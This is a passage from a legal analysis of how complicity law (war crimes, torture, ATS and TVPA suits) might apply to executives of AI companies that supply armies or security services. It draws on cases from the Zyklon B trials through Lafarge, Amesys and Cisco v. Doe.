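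A prosecutor would do better to focus on something the executive approved after learning of the crimes, such as a contract renewal, a software update or another month of hosting. Developers are therefore more exposed when they host a model than when the customer has its own copy. A company that hosts a model for an army continues to help every day, while one that delivered a copy to run on the army's own computers may have no help left to withdraw if it learns of abuses a year later.

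Bo (2024) argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that programmers' control over an autonomous weapon begins with its design and can continue after they finish the code. Their choices determine how the weapon recognises objects and reacts to changes around it. Programmers may have to update the system or adjust its target parameters before or during an operation, when they know far more about how the army will use it.

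Bo limits this control to risks that programmers could foresee and that fell within their job. A badly designed recognition algorithm could meet both conditions. Errors by an outside firm that labelled the training data, or an enemy's unexpected change of tactics, probably would not. A programmer's responsibility for a hacked weapon depends partly on whether the attack was foreseeable and preventable.

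Bo's analysis is about programmers as direct perpetrators, and she expressly leaves aiding and assisting to others. It still helps in a case against a helper by showing which design decisions could have had a substantial effect on the crime, but it helps less in proving the helper's mental state. Bo accepts that negligence is not enough for a war crime and that recklessness remains disputed under the Rome Statute. That an executive could foresee an army misusing a model does not alone prove that the executive knew the army was doing so.

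### "Digital co-perpetrators"

If an operator honestly relies on a targeting system's wrong recommendation, there may be no crime for anyone to have assisted. Scharf and Bazzy propose to fill this gap by treating such a system as a "digital co-perpetrator". Programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders could then be liable as accessories if they knowingly relied on or contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely.

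Scharf and Bazzy would base liability on whether people knowingly contributed to a dangerous system. They argue that this would remove a bad incentive, because if liability depends on understanding exactly how a system reached a decision, developers have a reason not to find out. They also prefer this test to strict liability, which would probably require states to amend the Rome Statute.

Scharf and Bazzy rely heavily on *Katanga*, which they read as allowing liability for knowing contributions with foreseeable results. But Article 25(3)(d) requires the contributor to know that a group of people intends to commit the crime. A supplier who knows that a targeting system is wrong in ten per cent of cases knows that it is dangerous, but does not thereby know that anyone intends to commit a crime. At times, Scharf and Bazzy would even extend liability to people who "should have known", words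 that do not appear in Article 25(3)(d).

The comparison with Katanga also counts against the paper's conclusion. The paper likens his supply of weapons to the way an AI system helps soldiers choose targets. By that comparison, the soldiers commit the crime and the AI is a form of help, not a perpetrator. The company's executives would be suppliers, like Katanga, and prosecutors could charge them under existing law if the executives knew what the soldiers intended. If the soldiers have no criminal intent, calling the software a co-perpetrator does not create a crime.

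### Joint criminal enterprise

The Yugoslavia tribunal also developed joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that holds members of a common criminal plan responsible for one another's crimes. Its extended form covers a crime outside the plan if the crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan and the accused knew it was possible but went ahead anyway. If a group agrees to expel villagers at gunpoint and one member shoots somebody dead, the others can be guilty of murder.

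Winter (2021) argues in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* that this extended form could reach some developers. He turns to it partly because he thinks aiding and abetting requires help specifically directed at a particular crime. That was a weak reason by 2021, since *Šainović* had rejected the requirement in 2014.

Winter distinguishes between programmers by how closely they work with an army. Programmers in uniform would usually belong to the group behind an operation, and he would have courts presume that they foresaw violations by autonomous weapons. Defence contractors might belong to it too, especially if their employer had lent them to a defence ministry. He would have courts presume that commercial programmers whose code could end up in almost any product did not foresee such violations, because they usually have no connection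 with the army and no idea how it will use their work. On this view, an AI company's executives would face much more risk of liability from a dedicated military project than from selling the army the same chatbot they sell to other customers.

The main problem is the common plan, which must itself involve a crime. Winter acknowledges this but suggests that army programmers will probably share the purpose of preparing to fight enemy forces, which is not a crime. A programmer who joins a lawful weapons project does not join a criminal enterprise just because the weapon later kills civilians. Winter also recognises that developers often write software before any common purpose exists, which makes it hard to argue that they should have foreseen a crime resulting from it.

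The extended form is controversial even without AI. Critics call it guilt by association, and one critic cited by Winter finds it perverse that prosecutors must prove more about a mere helper's state of mind than about an enterprise member's. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine. Scharf and Bazzy note that the ICC has never applied the extended form, and that the UN-backed court in Cambodia held that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

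The ICC uses a narrower rule for people who commit a crime together. They must share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, and each must make an essential contribution, without which the plan would fail. Coco gives the example of a general who deploys a targeting system known to mistake civilians for fighters. Intentionally working with the general, a data analyst hides the false positives and an engineer overrides the safeguards. All three could be guilty as perpetrators. An executive who knowingly agreed to such a plan and supplied something essential to it could also be guilty as a perpetrator, but one who merely sold the general an unreliable system could not.

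## Business executives prosecuted for complicity in atrocities

Business people have rarely stood trial as accomplices to atrocities. Most of those who did had supplied something physical, such as poison gas, chemicals or weapons. No court is known to have convicted an executive of complicity in international crimes for supplying software. The closest case is in France, where judges have finished investigating a surveillance company but have not yet sent the case to trial.

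### One gas, two verdicts

Zyklon B was a brand of hydrogen cyanide, a chemical long used to kill insects and delouse clothing. The version on sale contained a warning smell because the gas is so dangerous (Executed Today, *Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, Zyklon B manufacturers*, 2017). During the Second World War, the SS used Zyklon B to murder about a million people at Auschwitz, most of them Jews. Camp staff also kept using it against lice, so an order for Zyklon B did not show what the buyer meant to do with it.

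Bruno Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that distributed Zyklon B east of the river Elbe and sold it to several camps. In March 1946 a British military court tried him with Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior technician. *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's official law report, summarises the case as complicity in the murder of interned Allied civilians. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure that the SS had killed Allied nationals with the gas, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. Prosecutors did not also have to prove that Tesch wanted those deaths.

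The main dispute was what the men knew. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a business trip. According to Sehm, German officers had complained to Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was unhygienic, and Tesch had suggested gassing them instead and offered to train the men who would do it. A secretary said Tesch had told her that the gas was killing people as well as vermin. Tesch denied it all. The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, but he ran the firm whenever Tesch was away and could see the same reports and sales figures. The court convicted both men, and a British executioner hanged them that May.

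The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials* records that Drosihn was acquitted. The judge advocate had advised that even if Drosihn knew about the murders, he was not guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. An engineer at an AI company who learns of a customer's crimes but has no say over the contract could make the same argument.

Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried executives further up the supply chain. The chemical conglomerate IG Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, which controlled sales of Zyklon B and supplied Tesch's firm. Three IG Farben directors, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Karl Wurster, sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The tribunal acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved that the directors influenced how Degesch was run or knew how the SS was using the gas.

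The Nuremberg judges would not infer that knowledge from large sales to the camps, because so many people living in such filthy conditions would need a great deal of insecticide. The judge advocate in Hamburg, however, had suggested that Tesch and Weinbacher were sensitive about the size of the Auschwitz deliveries because they knew that delousing could not explain them. But the Hamburg court also had Sehm's testimony, and nobody gave comparable evidence against the three directors. Similarly, a tenfold increase in an army's data storage proves little by itself about what a cloud company's executives know, but it could be damaging evidence against an executive who has also read a report of what the army is storing.

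The tribunal convicted 13 of the 23 IG Farben managers it tried, five of them for using slave labour, chiefly at the factory the company was building near Auschwitz. The longest sentence was eight years.

Degesch's managing director, Gerhard Peters, was at greater legal risk than its board because Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer, had told him that the SS was killing people with the gas and had ordered a supply without the warning smell. German courts convicted Peters twice, but a Frankfurt court finally acquitted him in 1955, largely because nobody could prove that the SS had used those deliveries to kill. A supplier who knows of a crime may therefore be acquitted if prosecutors cannot prove that the goods were used in it.

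Friedrich Flick, a steel magnate, and Otto Steinbrinck, a former colleague, belonged to a circle of businessmen around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Each arranged donations of about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year. In 1947 another Nuremberg tribunal convicted both men of supporting a criminal organisation. The judges accepted that the donors might at first have thought they were paying for Himmler's cultural hobbies, but the payments had continued long after the SS's crimes were widely known. The judges thought it did not matter whether the SS spent the money on salaries or on poison gas.

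That reasoning is much harsher on suppliers than *Perišić*, in which the judges shielded general support for an army at war from criminal liability. But the Nuremberg judges were dealing with an indisputably criminal organisation, so their ruling is a poor precedent against a company that supplies an ordinary army. Flick's seven-year sentence also covered slave labour and plunder, while Steinbrinck, whom the tribunal convicted only on charges relating to the SS, received five years.

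### Chemicals for Iraq, guns for Liberia

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses the chemical in dyeing, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles.

In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas. The judges rejected his claim that he did not know what the chemical was for. He had dealt with Iraq's state buyers for years, concealed where shipments were going, and kept supplying the chemical after gas attacks were reported around the world. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that the Iraqi leadership intended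 to destroy the Kurds as a group. After two appeals, his sentence was 16 years and six months.

Dutch law made the war crimes charge easier to prove. Under its rule of conditional intent, prosecutors need only show that the accused knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the crime would happen. This standard is closer to recklessness than to the knowledge or purpose tests that international courts use. An executive who thinks a customer is quite likely to misuse a system, and sells it anyway, would therefore be at greater risk in the Netherlands than at the ICC.

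In 2017 an appeals court applied the same rule to Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch businessman who ran timber companies in Liberia under Charles Taylor. The court found that he had imported weapons for Taylor's forces through a port his company controlled, and had lent them trucks, staff and company premises. The forces used this help in attacks on towns in Liberia and Guinea. Because he was close to Taylor and people generally knew how those forces fought, the judges held that he had accepted that war crimes were likely. They sentenced him to 19 years in prison.

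Before the 2017 judgment, a trial court had convicted Kouwenhoven only of breaking an arms embargo, and a different appeals court had then acquitted him of everything. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered a rehearing. By the time of the 2017 judgment he was in South Africa, and he fought extradition from there.

### Lafarge and the cost of staying open

The French cement company Lafarge kept its factory in northern Syria running after civil war broke out. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) reports that the judicial inquiry valued the company's arrangements with armed groups, including Islamic State (ISIS), at at least €13 million. Lafarge allegedly bought raw materials from ISIS and obtained passes for the group's checkpoints.

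In 2019 a Paris appeals court dismissed the charge that Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity, because the payments had an economic purpose. In 2021 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, reversed that ruling. It held that paying millions of dollars to an organisation one knows to be criminal can be enough for complicity, even if the payer did not want the crimes to happen. The ruling applies the knowledge test and largely rules out the defence that a company was only doing business. The case was still under investigation, so a trial court would have to decide what Lafarge knew.

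Only the company is under investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity. Its former executives stood trial in Paris in late 2025 for financing terrorism, and four of them also for breaking sanctions. Financing terrorism means providing money with the intention that it fund terrorist acts, or knowing that it will, and the offence is complete even if no attack follows. Prosecutors therefore did not have to connect any of the roughly €4.7 million at issue to a particular killing. An equivalent offence of knowingly supplying AI services to a listed group would remove the need to prove such a connection, the problem that led to Peters's acquittal.

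Prosecutors told the court that the case against Lafarge was about "individuals who could have chosen to leave", according to the *Weekly Report* (2025) of ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the case. They asked for six years in prison for Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, and five for his deputy, Christian Herrault. The court gave judgment on 13 April 2026. *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Gide, describes an increased criminal risk for international groups and their executives, which indicates that the ruling went against the defence.

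Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations, and agreed to pay $778 million. According to press reports cited by TRIAL International, the company's chair blamed former executives in court, saying they had knowingly and wilfully agreed to the payments to those organisations. Once a company wants to settle, its interests can diverge sharply from those of its former managers.

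### Lundin's request for security

Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter held senior posts at the Swedish company Lundin Oil when it explored for oil in southern Sudan. Swedish prosecutors charged them in 2021 with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. The prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to make its army responsible for security in the exploration area. The army and allied militias did not control that area and allegedly attacked civilians to take it.

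Prosecutors allege that when the two men made those requests, they either understood how the army would fight or were indifferent to it. Both men deny the charges, and one of their lawyers told Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, that anything other than a complete acquittal was unthinkable.

The charge is unusual because it alleges that Lundin Oil gave the army a reason to take the land, not that it sold the army anything. If the court accepts that theory, a company could become an accomplice through its requests to a government, such as a demand that soldiers clear a site for a data centre.

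The hearings lasted 243 days (Stenlund, 2026, *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*). Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, calls the trial the most extensive in Swedish criminal history and puts the defence's bill at up to 800 million kronor. The judges had planned to rule on 3 December 2026 but postponed the judgment to 17 February 2027 because they needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, 2026, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*).

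### Amesys and the Libyan surveillance system

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a surveillance system called EAGLE. The system intercepted communications and helped officers process and analyse them. It used deep packet inspection, a technique for reading the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network. The deal became widely known in 2011, when the Wall Street Journal reported on it after Gaddafi's government lost control of Tripoli.

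That October the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and its French member organisation filed a criminal complaint accusing Amesys and its managers of complicity in torture. Six Libyans later joined the case. Afriques en Lutte's *Libye -Affaire Amesys* reports that five opponents of Gaddafi described mock executions, electric shocks and beatings, and traces their torture to an email. In 2016 investigators received dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services. TRIAL International says these reportedly showed the regime using Amesys's technology extensively to track, arrest and torture its opponents.

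The prosecution has to prove that the secret police used EAGLE to read a person's messages, identified the person through them, and then arrested and tortured that person. If the police already knew of the victim from an informer, EAGLE may have contributed little. Evidence that interrogators confronted a prisoner with printed emails is much stronger than a manual showing only what the system could do.

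What the executives knew is more contested. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges* reports FIDH's claim that Amesys knew Libya would use the equipment against the opposition. The company has replied that it made the deal when France and other Western countries were seeking better relations with Gaddafi, who visited Paris in 2007. That explains why the sale seemed respectable, but it does not answer the accusation, because a government can encourage trade with a regime whose security services are widely known to be brutal.

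The charge is complicity in torture, and an executive can know that a customer will spy on its opponents without knowing that it will torture them. FIDH's claim, even if true, is therefore only part of the proof. Prosecutors can try to prove the rest with Libya's human rights record and the identity of Amesys's contacts. French journalists reported that its main contact was Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief, whom a Paris court had convicted in his absence of bombing a French airliner. An executive who sold such a man a system for finding people would struggle to claim that he expected lawful arrests.

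In 2012 the Paris prosecutor's office saw insufficient grounds for an investigation, but an investigating judge opened one anyway. In 2017 the judges made Amesys an "assisted witness", a French status between witness and suspect. In 2021 they placed the company, two executives and two employees under formal investigation. The executives included Philippe Vannier, chief executive until 2010. In November 2022 an appeals court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but annulled those against the employees.

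Both the defence and the prosecutor then asked for an expert to examine what EAGLE could do. The judges thought this unnecessary, but the appeals court overruled them in part, and the expert reported in March 2025. The analysis could help either side. If EAGLE let officers search by name and read a whole mailbox, the company would struggle to present it as a tool for maintaining a network. If it could not have produced the intercepts that victims remember, the link between EAGLE and their torture would be weaker. An AI case would need the same kind of evidence about the version of the model that the customer was using at the time.

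The judges completed their investigation on 18 September 2025. According to TRIAL International's April 2026 review, the prosecutor would next recommend a trial, a dismissal or further inquiries, and the judges would then decide.

### Nexa and Qosmos

Amesys's surveillance business later became Nexa Technologies. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* quotes the French magazine Télérama as saying that Amesys changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt's new government. The company sold Cerebro, another interception system, to the government of President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, which was jailing its opponents in large numbers.

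In 2021 judges charged three current or former Nexa executives, and then the company, with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. SecurityWeek reported that Amnesty International called the charges against Nexa and another surveillance firm "unprecedented". According to FIDH, the judges were also looking at sales to Saudi Arabia.

The complainants' case on knowledge looked stronger against Nexa than against Amesys. Anyone who had come over from Amesys knew that Libyans had already accused the business of complicity in torture, so they had been warned before selling to another repressive government. A Paris appeals court still quashed the charges against Nexa and its managers in December 2022, though it allowed the judges to continue investigating (VOA). Apparently, a complaint about one customer is not enough to prove complicity in the crimes of another. The inquiry was still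 open in the spring of 2026.

Qosmos, a third French company, made software for analysing network traffic. Its technology was meant for a surveillance system that Italian and German companies were building for Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. FIDH and its French member filed a complaint in 2012. Qosmos said that it had left the project in 2011, before the system was working, and the judges eventually dropped the case. A supplier that withdraws before anyone can use its product has not helped anyone commit a crime, regardless of what its managers knew when they signed the contract.

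FIDH said that by bringing the 2021 charges, French judges recognized that complicity could cover surveillance companies. That is fair, but the judges needed only serious or consistent evidence to bring the charges, and the appeals court later rejected several of them. Victims have made similar arguments in American civil courts, most prominently against Cisco.

### What the convicted suppliers had in common

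The table leaves out executives who took part in the killing themselves, such as Musema, the tea factory director. "Alleged" marks claims that a court has not accepted as proved.

| Accused and supply | Knew of the criminal use | Dealt with the perpetrators | Continued after a warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch and Weinbacher: Zyklon B | Yes | Tesch yes; Weinbacher not shown | Yes | Hanged in 1946 |
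| Three IG Farben directors: Zyklon B, through Degesch | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Acquitted in 1948 |
| Flick and Steinbrinck: money for the SS | Yes | Yes, through Himmler's circle | Yes | Seven and five years |
| Van Anraat: mustard gas ingredient | Yes | Yes, Iraq's state buyers | Yes | 16 years and six months |
| Kouwenhoven: weapons, trucks and staff | Accepted a considerable chance | Yes, Charles Taylor | Yes | 19 years |
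| Lafarge and former executives: payments to armed groups | Alleged | Alleged, partly through intermediaries | Alleged | Financing judgment in April 2026; complicity inquiry into the company continues |
| Lundin and Schneiter: requests for army security | Alleged | Alleged, Sudan's government | Alleged | Judgment due in February 2027 |
| Amesys and two executives: EAGLE | Alleged | Alleged, Libyan intelligence | Unclear | Awaiting a decision on trial |
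| Nexa and its executives: Cerebro | Alleged | Alleged, Egypt's government | Alleged, after the Libyan complaint | Charges quashed in 2022; inquiry open |
| Qosmos: traffic analysis for Syria | Alleged | Through other contractors | Said it withdrew | Case dropped |

Every supplier convicted of complicity knew what the recipient was doing, or accepted a considerable chance of it, and carried on. Many dealt personally with the perpetrators, but Weinbacher's conviction did not depend on such dealings. Most supplied a specific product that the crime required, though Flick supplied only money. The product could have ordinary uses, as both Zyklon B and thiodiglycol did.

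These features are evidence, not formal elements of the offence. Meetings with the perpetrator, a product made to order and a warning from a colleague all help judges conclude that the accused knew. Prosecutors may also choose cases with plenty of such evidence. An executive whose conduct shows only two of the features is not necessarily safe, because few courts have had to decide a case like that.

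Who gets prosecuted also depends heavily on politics and nationality. The Allies tried German industrialists after winning the war. Many foreign companies contributed to Iraq's chemical weapons programme, but van Anraat is the only supplier known to have been convicted of complicity in the attacks. The Amesys investigation exists because French law let two human rights groups take their complaint directly to an investigating judge, who could open a case even though the prosecutor's office thought the grounds were insufficient. Executives whose customer is an ally of their own government have so far faced little risk of prosecution at home.

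The delays make it even harder to draw lessons for AI. Tesch was hanged within about a year of the war's end, but van Anraat's first conviction came 17 years after his last deliveries, and the Lundin judgment will come more than 23 years after the alleged crimes. French courts have moved faster against people closer to the violence. Claude Muhayimana, a Rwandan hotel driver, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2021 for taking militiamen to massacre sites, eight years after the complaint against him. The complaint against Amesys is more than 15 years old, and no court has yet ruled on whether its executives are guilty.

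### Which AI suppliers come closest

Executives whose company sells the same general-purpose model to everyone look most like the IG Farben directors. The company makes no product for the abuser, most customers sign up without speaking to its staff, and executives can learn little about a particular crime from total usage figures. This changes once the company assigns a team to a security ministry's account, or once its own investigators write a report on what the ministry is doing. An executive who then renews the contract has much in common with Tesch, who could not plausibly treat the camps as ordinary customers.

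A contractor that builds a targeting system for one army meets two of the conditions, because it makes a specific product and works closely with its users. It also knows the system's intended use, but attacking enemy forces is lawful. Prosecutors would need evidence that the executives learned of unlawful attacks, and secrecy may keep the executives from finding out. Component suppliers are even further removed from the attacks. French judges have been investigating Exxelia for years over a sensor it made, which was allegedly part of a missile that killed three children in Gaza in 2014. TRIAL International lists the inquiry as still open.

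Surveillance vendors are the most exposed to prosecution. Their products exist to find particular people, their engineers usually install the system and train the officers who will use it, and the customer's treatment of prisoners is often public knowledge before the sale. An AI laboratory would be in the same position if it tuned a model for a secret police force to pick out dissidents from intercepted messages, then kept the system running after released prisoners described their interrogations. Its executives could still argue that prosecutors had not linked the model to any one victim's torture. Detailed logs of the officers' searches could show whether there was such a link, and an AI company that hosts the system is likely to have them.

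## Civil suits against companies for complicity abroad

Victims of a foreign government can't force a US prosecutor to charge the company that equipped it, but they can sue. From 1980, foreign victims brought such suits in US federal courts, mainly under the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) and the Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA). On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* blocked nearly all of these suits against companies and executives. The case concerned a surveillance system that Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, had allegedly built for the Chinese police.

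### Two old routes into federal court

The Alien Tort Statute (ATS), passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over torts "committed in violation of the law of nations". A tort is a civil wrong, such as an assault, for which the victim can claim damages. Congress passed the law after an attack on a French diplomat in Philadelphia showed that the national government had no courts for such cases. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when a federal appeals court let a Paraguayan father sue over the torture and killing of his son. Lawyers later used it against companies accused of helping abusive governments.

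The TVPA, which Congress passed in the early 1990s, lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture or unlawful killing with a foreign government's authority. US citizens can use it too. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" means a human being, so victims cannot sue a company under the TVPA. Plaintiffs therefore had reason to sue the company under the ATS and its executives under the TVPA.

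The Supreme Court narrowed the ATS in four decisions before *Cisco*:

- *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) held that the ATS gives courts jurisdiction but does not itself create a right to sue. Judges could still recognise a few new claims, if the international rule was as clear and accepted as the eighteenth-century rules on piracy, ambassadors and safe passage, and if allowing the claim was prudent.
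- *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) rejected a suit by Nigerians who accused oil companies of aiding Nigerian forces. The ATS does not cover conduct outside the United States.
- *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) ruled out suits against foreign companies.
- *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) concerned child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The Court held that making general corporate decisions in the United States was not a sufficient connection to the country.

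After *Nestlé*, the best remaining target was an American company that had done its share of the work at home.

### What Cisco allegedly built

In 1999 the Chinese authorities banned Falun Gong, a religious movement, and began a campaign that Communist Party officials called *douzheng*, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle". In 2011 a group of Falun Gong practitioners sued Cisco and two of its executives. All the plaintiffs except Charles Lee were Chinese nationals. The case never reached trial, so judges assumed the allegations were true when they decided whether the law allowed the claims. Cisco has denied tailoring its products for repression.

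In the Ninth Circuit case *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's engineers in California designed much of the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the Chinese police wanted but China did not have the technology to build. The design allegedly included a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that identified Falun Gong believers. The plaintiffs said the system gave police across the country access to files on believers' families, contacts and earlier interrogations, and that Cisco also trained officers and updated the signatures. Nearly all of them said that their captors had used information from the Golden Shield while torturing them.

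The complaint names John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, and Fredy Cheung, a vice-president of its Chinese subsidiary. Chambers allegedly met China's president, Jiang Zemin, several times to discuss the system, and expressed support for its *douzheng* goals. Shareholders had raised human rights concerns with him directly. Both men allegedly received sales presentations that mentioned *douzheng*, and both sat on the board that controlled Cisco's business in China.

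In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed Alien Tort Statute (ATS) claims against Cisco to proceed. It applied the customary international law rule on aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge of the crime and a substantial effect on it. Cisco argued that police could use its tools lawfully. The court replied that the help's actual effect is what matters, citing the conviction of Zyklon B's suppliers.

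The court let the ATS claims proceed against the company but not against the executives. It treated Chambers's approval of decisions in California as general corporate activity, and his meetings had taken place in China. The plaintiffs alleged no conduct by Cheung in the United States. But the court let Lee sue both men under the TVPA, because it read the word "subjects" in that statute to include people who help a torturer. All three judges agreed on the TVPA claim, but one, Morgan Christen, would have dismissed the ATS claims because the plaintiffs could win only by proving that the Chinese state had violated international law, which could damage relations with China.

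### The Supreme Court's reasons

In Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion, six justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the ATS over violations of international law. Barrett reasoned mainly that such suits inherently affect foreign policy, which belongs to the president and Congress, and that only Congress should create rights to sue. Under the Court's recent cases, judges must not create a damages claim if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett found at least two such reasons in every ATS case: the risk to foreign relations and the narrower remedy Congress had already provided in the TVPA.

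Sonia Sotomayor dissented with Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the majority left the three eighteenth-century claims in place, although the statute doesn't mention them either. She saw no reason why judges could recognise a claim for piracy but not one for torture. She cited legal opinions from the 1790s that treated the statute as covering other wrongs, such as plundering a British colony. She also doubted that this suit would harm relations with China, since both Congress and the executive had repeatedly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. That is a strong reply to the claim that such suits always endanger foreign policy, but a weaker one to the majority's other reason, that Congress never authorised them.

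The vote on the TVPA was eight to one. The majority reasoned that when Congress wants helpers to pay damages, it says so expressly, and the TVPA does not mention aiding and abetting. To "subject" someone to torture means to cause them to undergo it, whereas a helper may be several steps removed from the torture. Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but objected to any suggestion that Congress must use particular words.

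Sotomayor, alone on this question, gave the example of someone who rounds people up and delivers them to a secret prison for another person to torture. In ordinary English, the person who delivers the prisoners subjects them to torture. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly extend to a supplier, because a company that sells the police a database has not handed anyone over. She also relied on command responsibility, which Cisco and the US government both accepted is covered by the TVPA. She thought it would be odd if a superior who failed to stop torture could be liable but a person who knowingly supplied the torturer could not.

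### What the ruling closes

The ATS ruling bars more than complicity claims. Foreigners can no longer bring judge-made claims under the statute against anyone, including people who commit torture themselves, unless the wrong corresponds to piracy, an attack on an ambassador or a breach of safe passage.

An appeals court overturned the first large verdict within ten weeks of *Cisco*. In 2024 a jury had found that CACI, an American military contractor, conspired in the torture of three men at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, and awarded each man $14 million. After *Cisco*, the men argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The Fourth Circuit (2026) rejected the argument on 28 August and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

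The TVPA still covers people who torture and, as the majority noted, people who order torture. Victims could perhaps also sue an executive under it as the superior of employees who took part in torture with a foreign government's authority. They cannot sue an executive under it for merely approving a sale, whatever the executive knew.

None of this changes criminal law, because *Cisco* is about who may sue. Its point about Congress's silence doesn't apply to federal prosecutions, since a general statute already punishes anyone who aids a federal crime. Torture abroad is a federal crime if the offender is an American or is later found in the United States. In 2023 a jury in Pennsylvania convicted Ross Roggio, an American businessman, of torture in Iraqi Kurdistan, where he had arranged for soldiers to abduct and abuse an employee. Roggio directed the abuse himself, so his conviction is little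 guide to how a court would treat a supplier. But prosecutors could in theory charge an executive with aiding torture on facts like those alleged against Chambers, if they could prove intent.

### Why AI suppliers had reason to watch

For three years, the Ninth Circuit decision was the most threatening American precedent for companies that sell surveillance technology to governments. EFF, a digital rights group, considered the decision's treatment of products with several uses crucial, because companies often cite lawful uses to deny responsibility for abuse.

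An AI developer could easily repeat the conduct alleged against Cisco. Suppose it tuned a model for a security ministry to recognise members of a banned religion, much as Cisco's signatures allegedly did. It would have made a customised product for a state customer, and its staff would know from the request whom the ministry was looking for.

The judges also thought Cisco's help mattered more because China could not then build the system itself. That reasoning would count against a developer whose models were well ahead of anything the customer could get elsewhere. It would matter much less if the customer could download a similar model for free.

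The Ninth Circuit's decision bound federal trial judges only in the western states that the court covers, and the Supreme Court has now reversed it. The Ninth Circuit's analysis of customary law may still interest foreign courts, since the Supreme Court majority did not say that Cisco's alleged conduct was lawful under international law. Inside the United States, the decision's main practical effect was probably on settlements, and companies may now pay fewer of them, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026).

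### The routes that remain

Livshiz, Harkness and George (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, warn companies that litigation risk "migrates rather than disappears". The main alternative legal routes differ in who can sue and whether they can sue an executive personally.

| Route | Who can sue | Whether it reaches executives |
|---|---|---|
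| Anti-Terrorism Act | US nationals injured by international terrorism, and their families | Yes, if they knowingly gave substantial assistance |
| Federal trafficking law | Victims of trafficking or forced labour | Yes, in principle |
| State tort law | Anyone, if the court has jurisdiction over the defendant | Yes, for their own part in the wrong |
| Foreign law in a US court | Anyone, if the court has jurisdiction over the defendant | Depends on the foreign law |
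| Suits in Europe | Usually anyone harmed, if the defendant is based there | Possible, but claimants nearly always sue companies |

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets victims claim three times their losses. Unlike the TVPA, it has expressly covered helpers since 2016. But the helper must have assisted an attack by a group that the US government had already designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. After *Taamneh*, providing a general service that terrorists happen to use is not enough. The Act is therefore of little use against a company that equips a foreign army, with rare exceptions such as Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which the government designated in 2019. In 2023 hundreds of Yazidi Americans used the Act to sue Lafarge over its payments to Islamic State.

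The trafficking law is even narrower. It might apply if a company knowingly profited from forced labour in a venture that labelled its training data, but not if police used its software to find dissidents.

### Ordinary torts in American courts

Torture is also an assault under state law. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* included claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment from the start, and are now trying to revive them. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) describes the briefs both sides filed in the Ninth Circuit on 2 September. The plaintiffs argue that the ATS still gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's tort claim if another law supplies the right to sue. Cisco replies that they raised the argument too late, and that accepting it would bring back what the Supreme Court had just rejected.

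The plaintiffs have the better reading of *Cisco*, which reaffirmed that the ATS is a jurisdictional statute and did not discuss state law. Whether the Constitution lets federal courts hear such claims is less certain. If the plaintiffs lose, they could sue in state court, where time limits may be a serious obstacle for events more than 20 years old.

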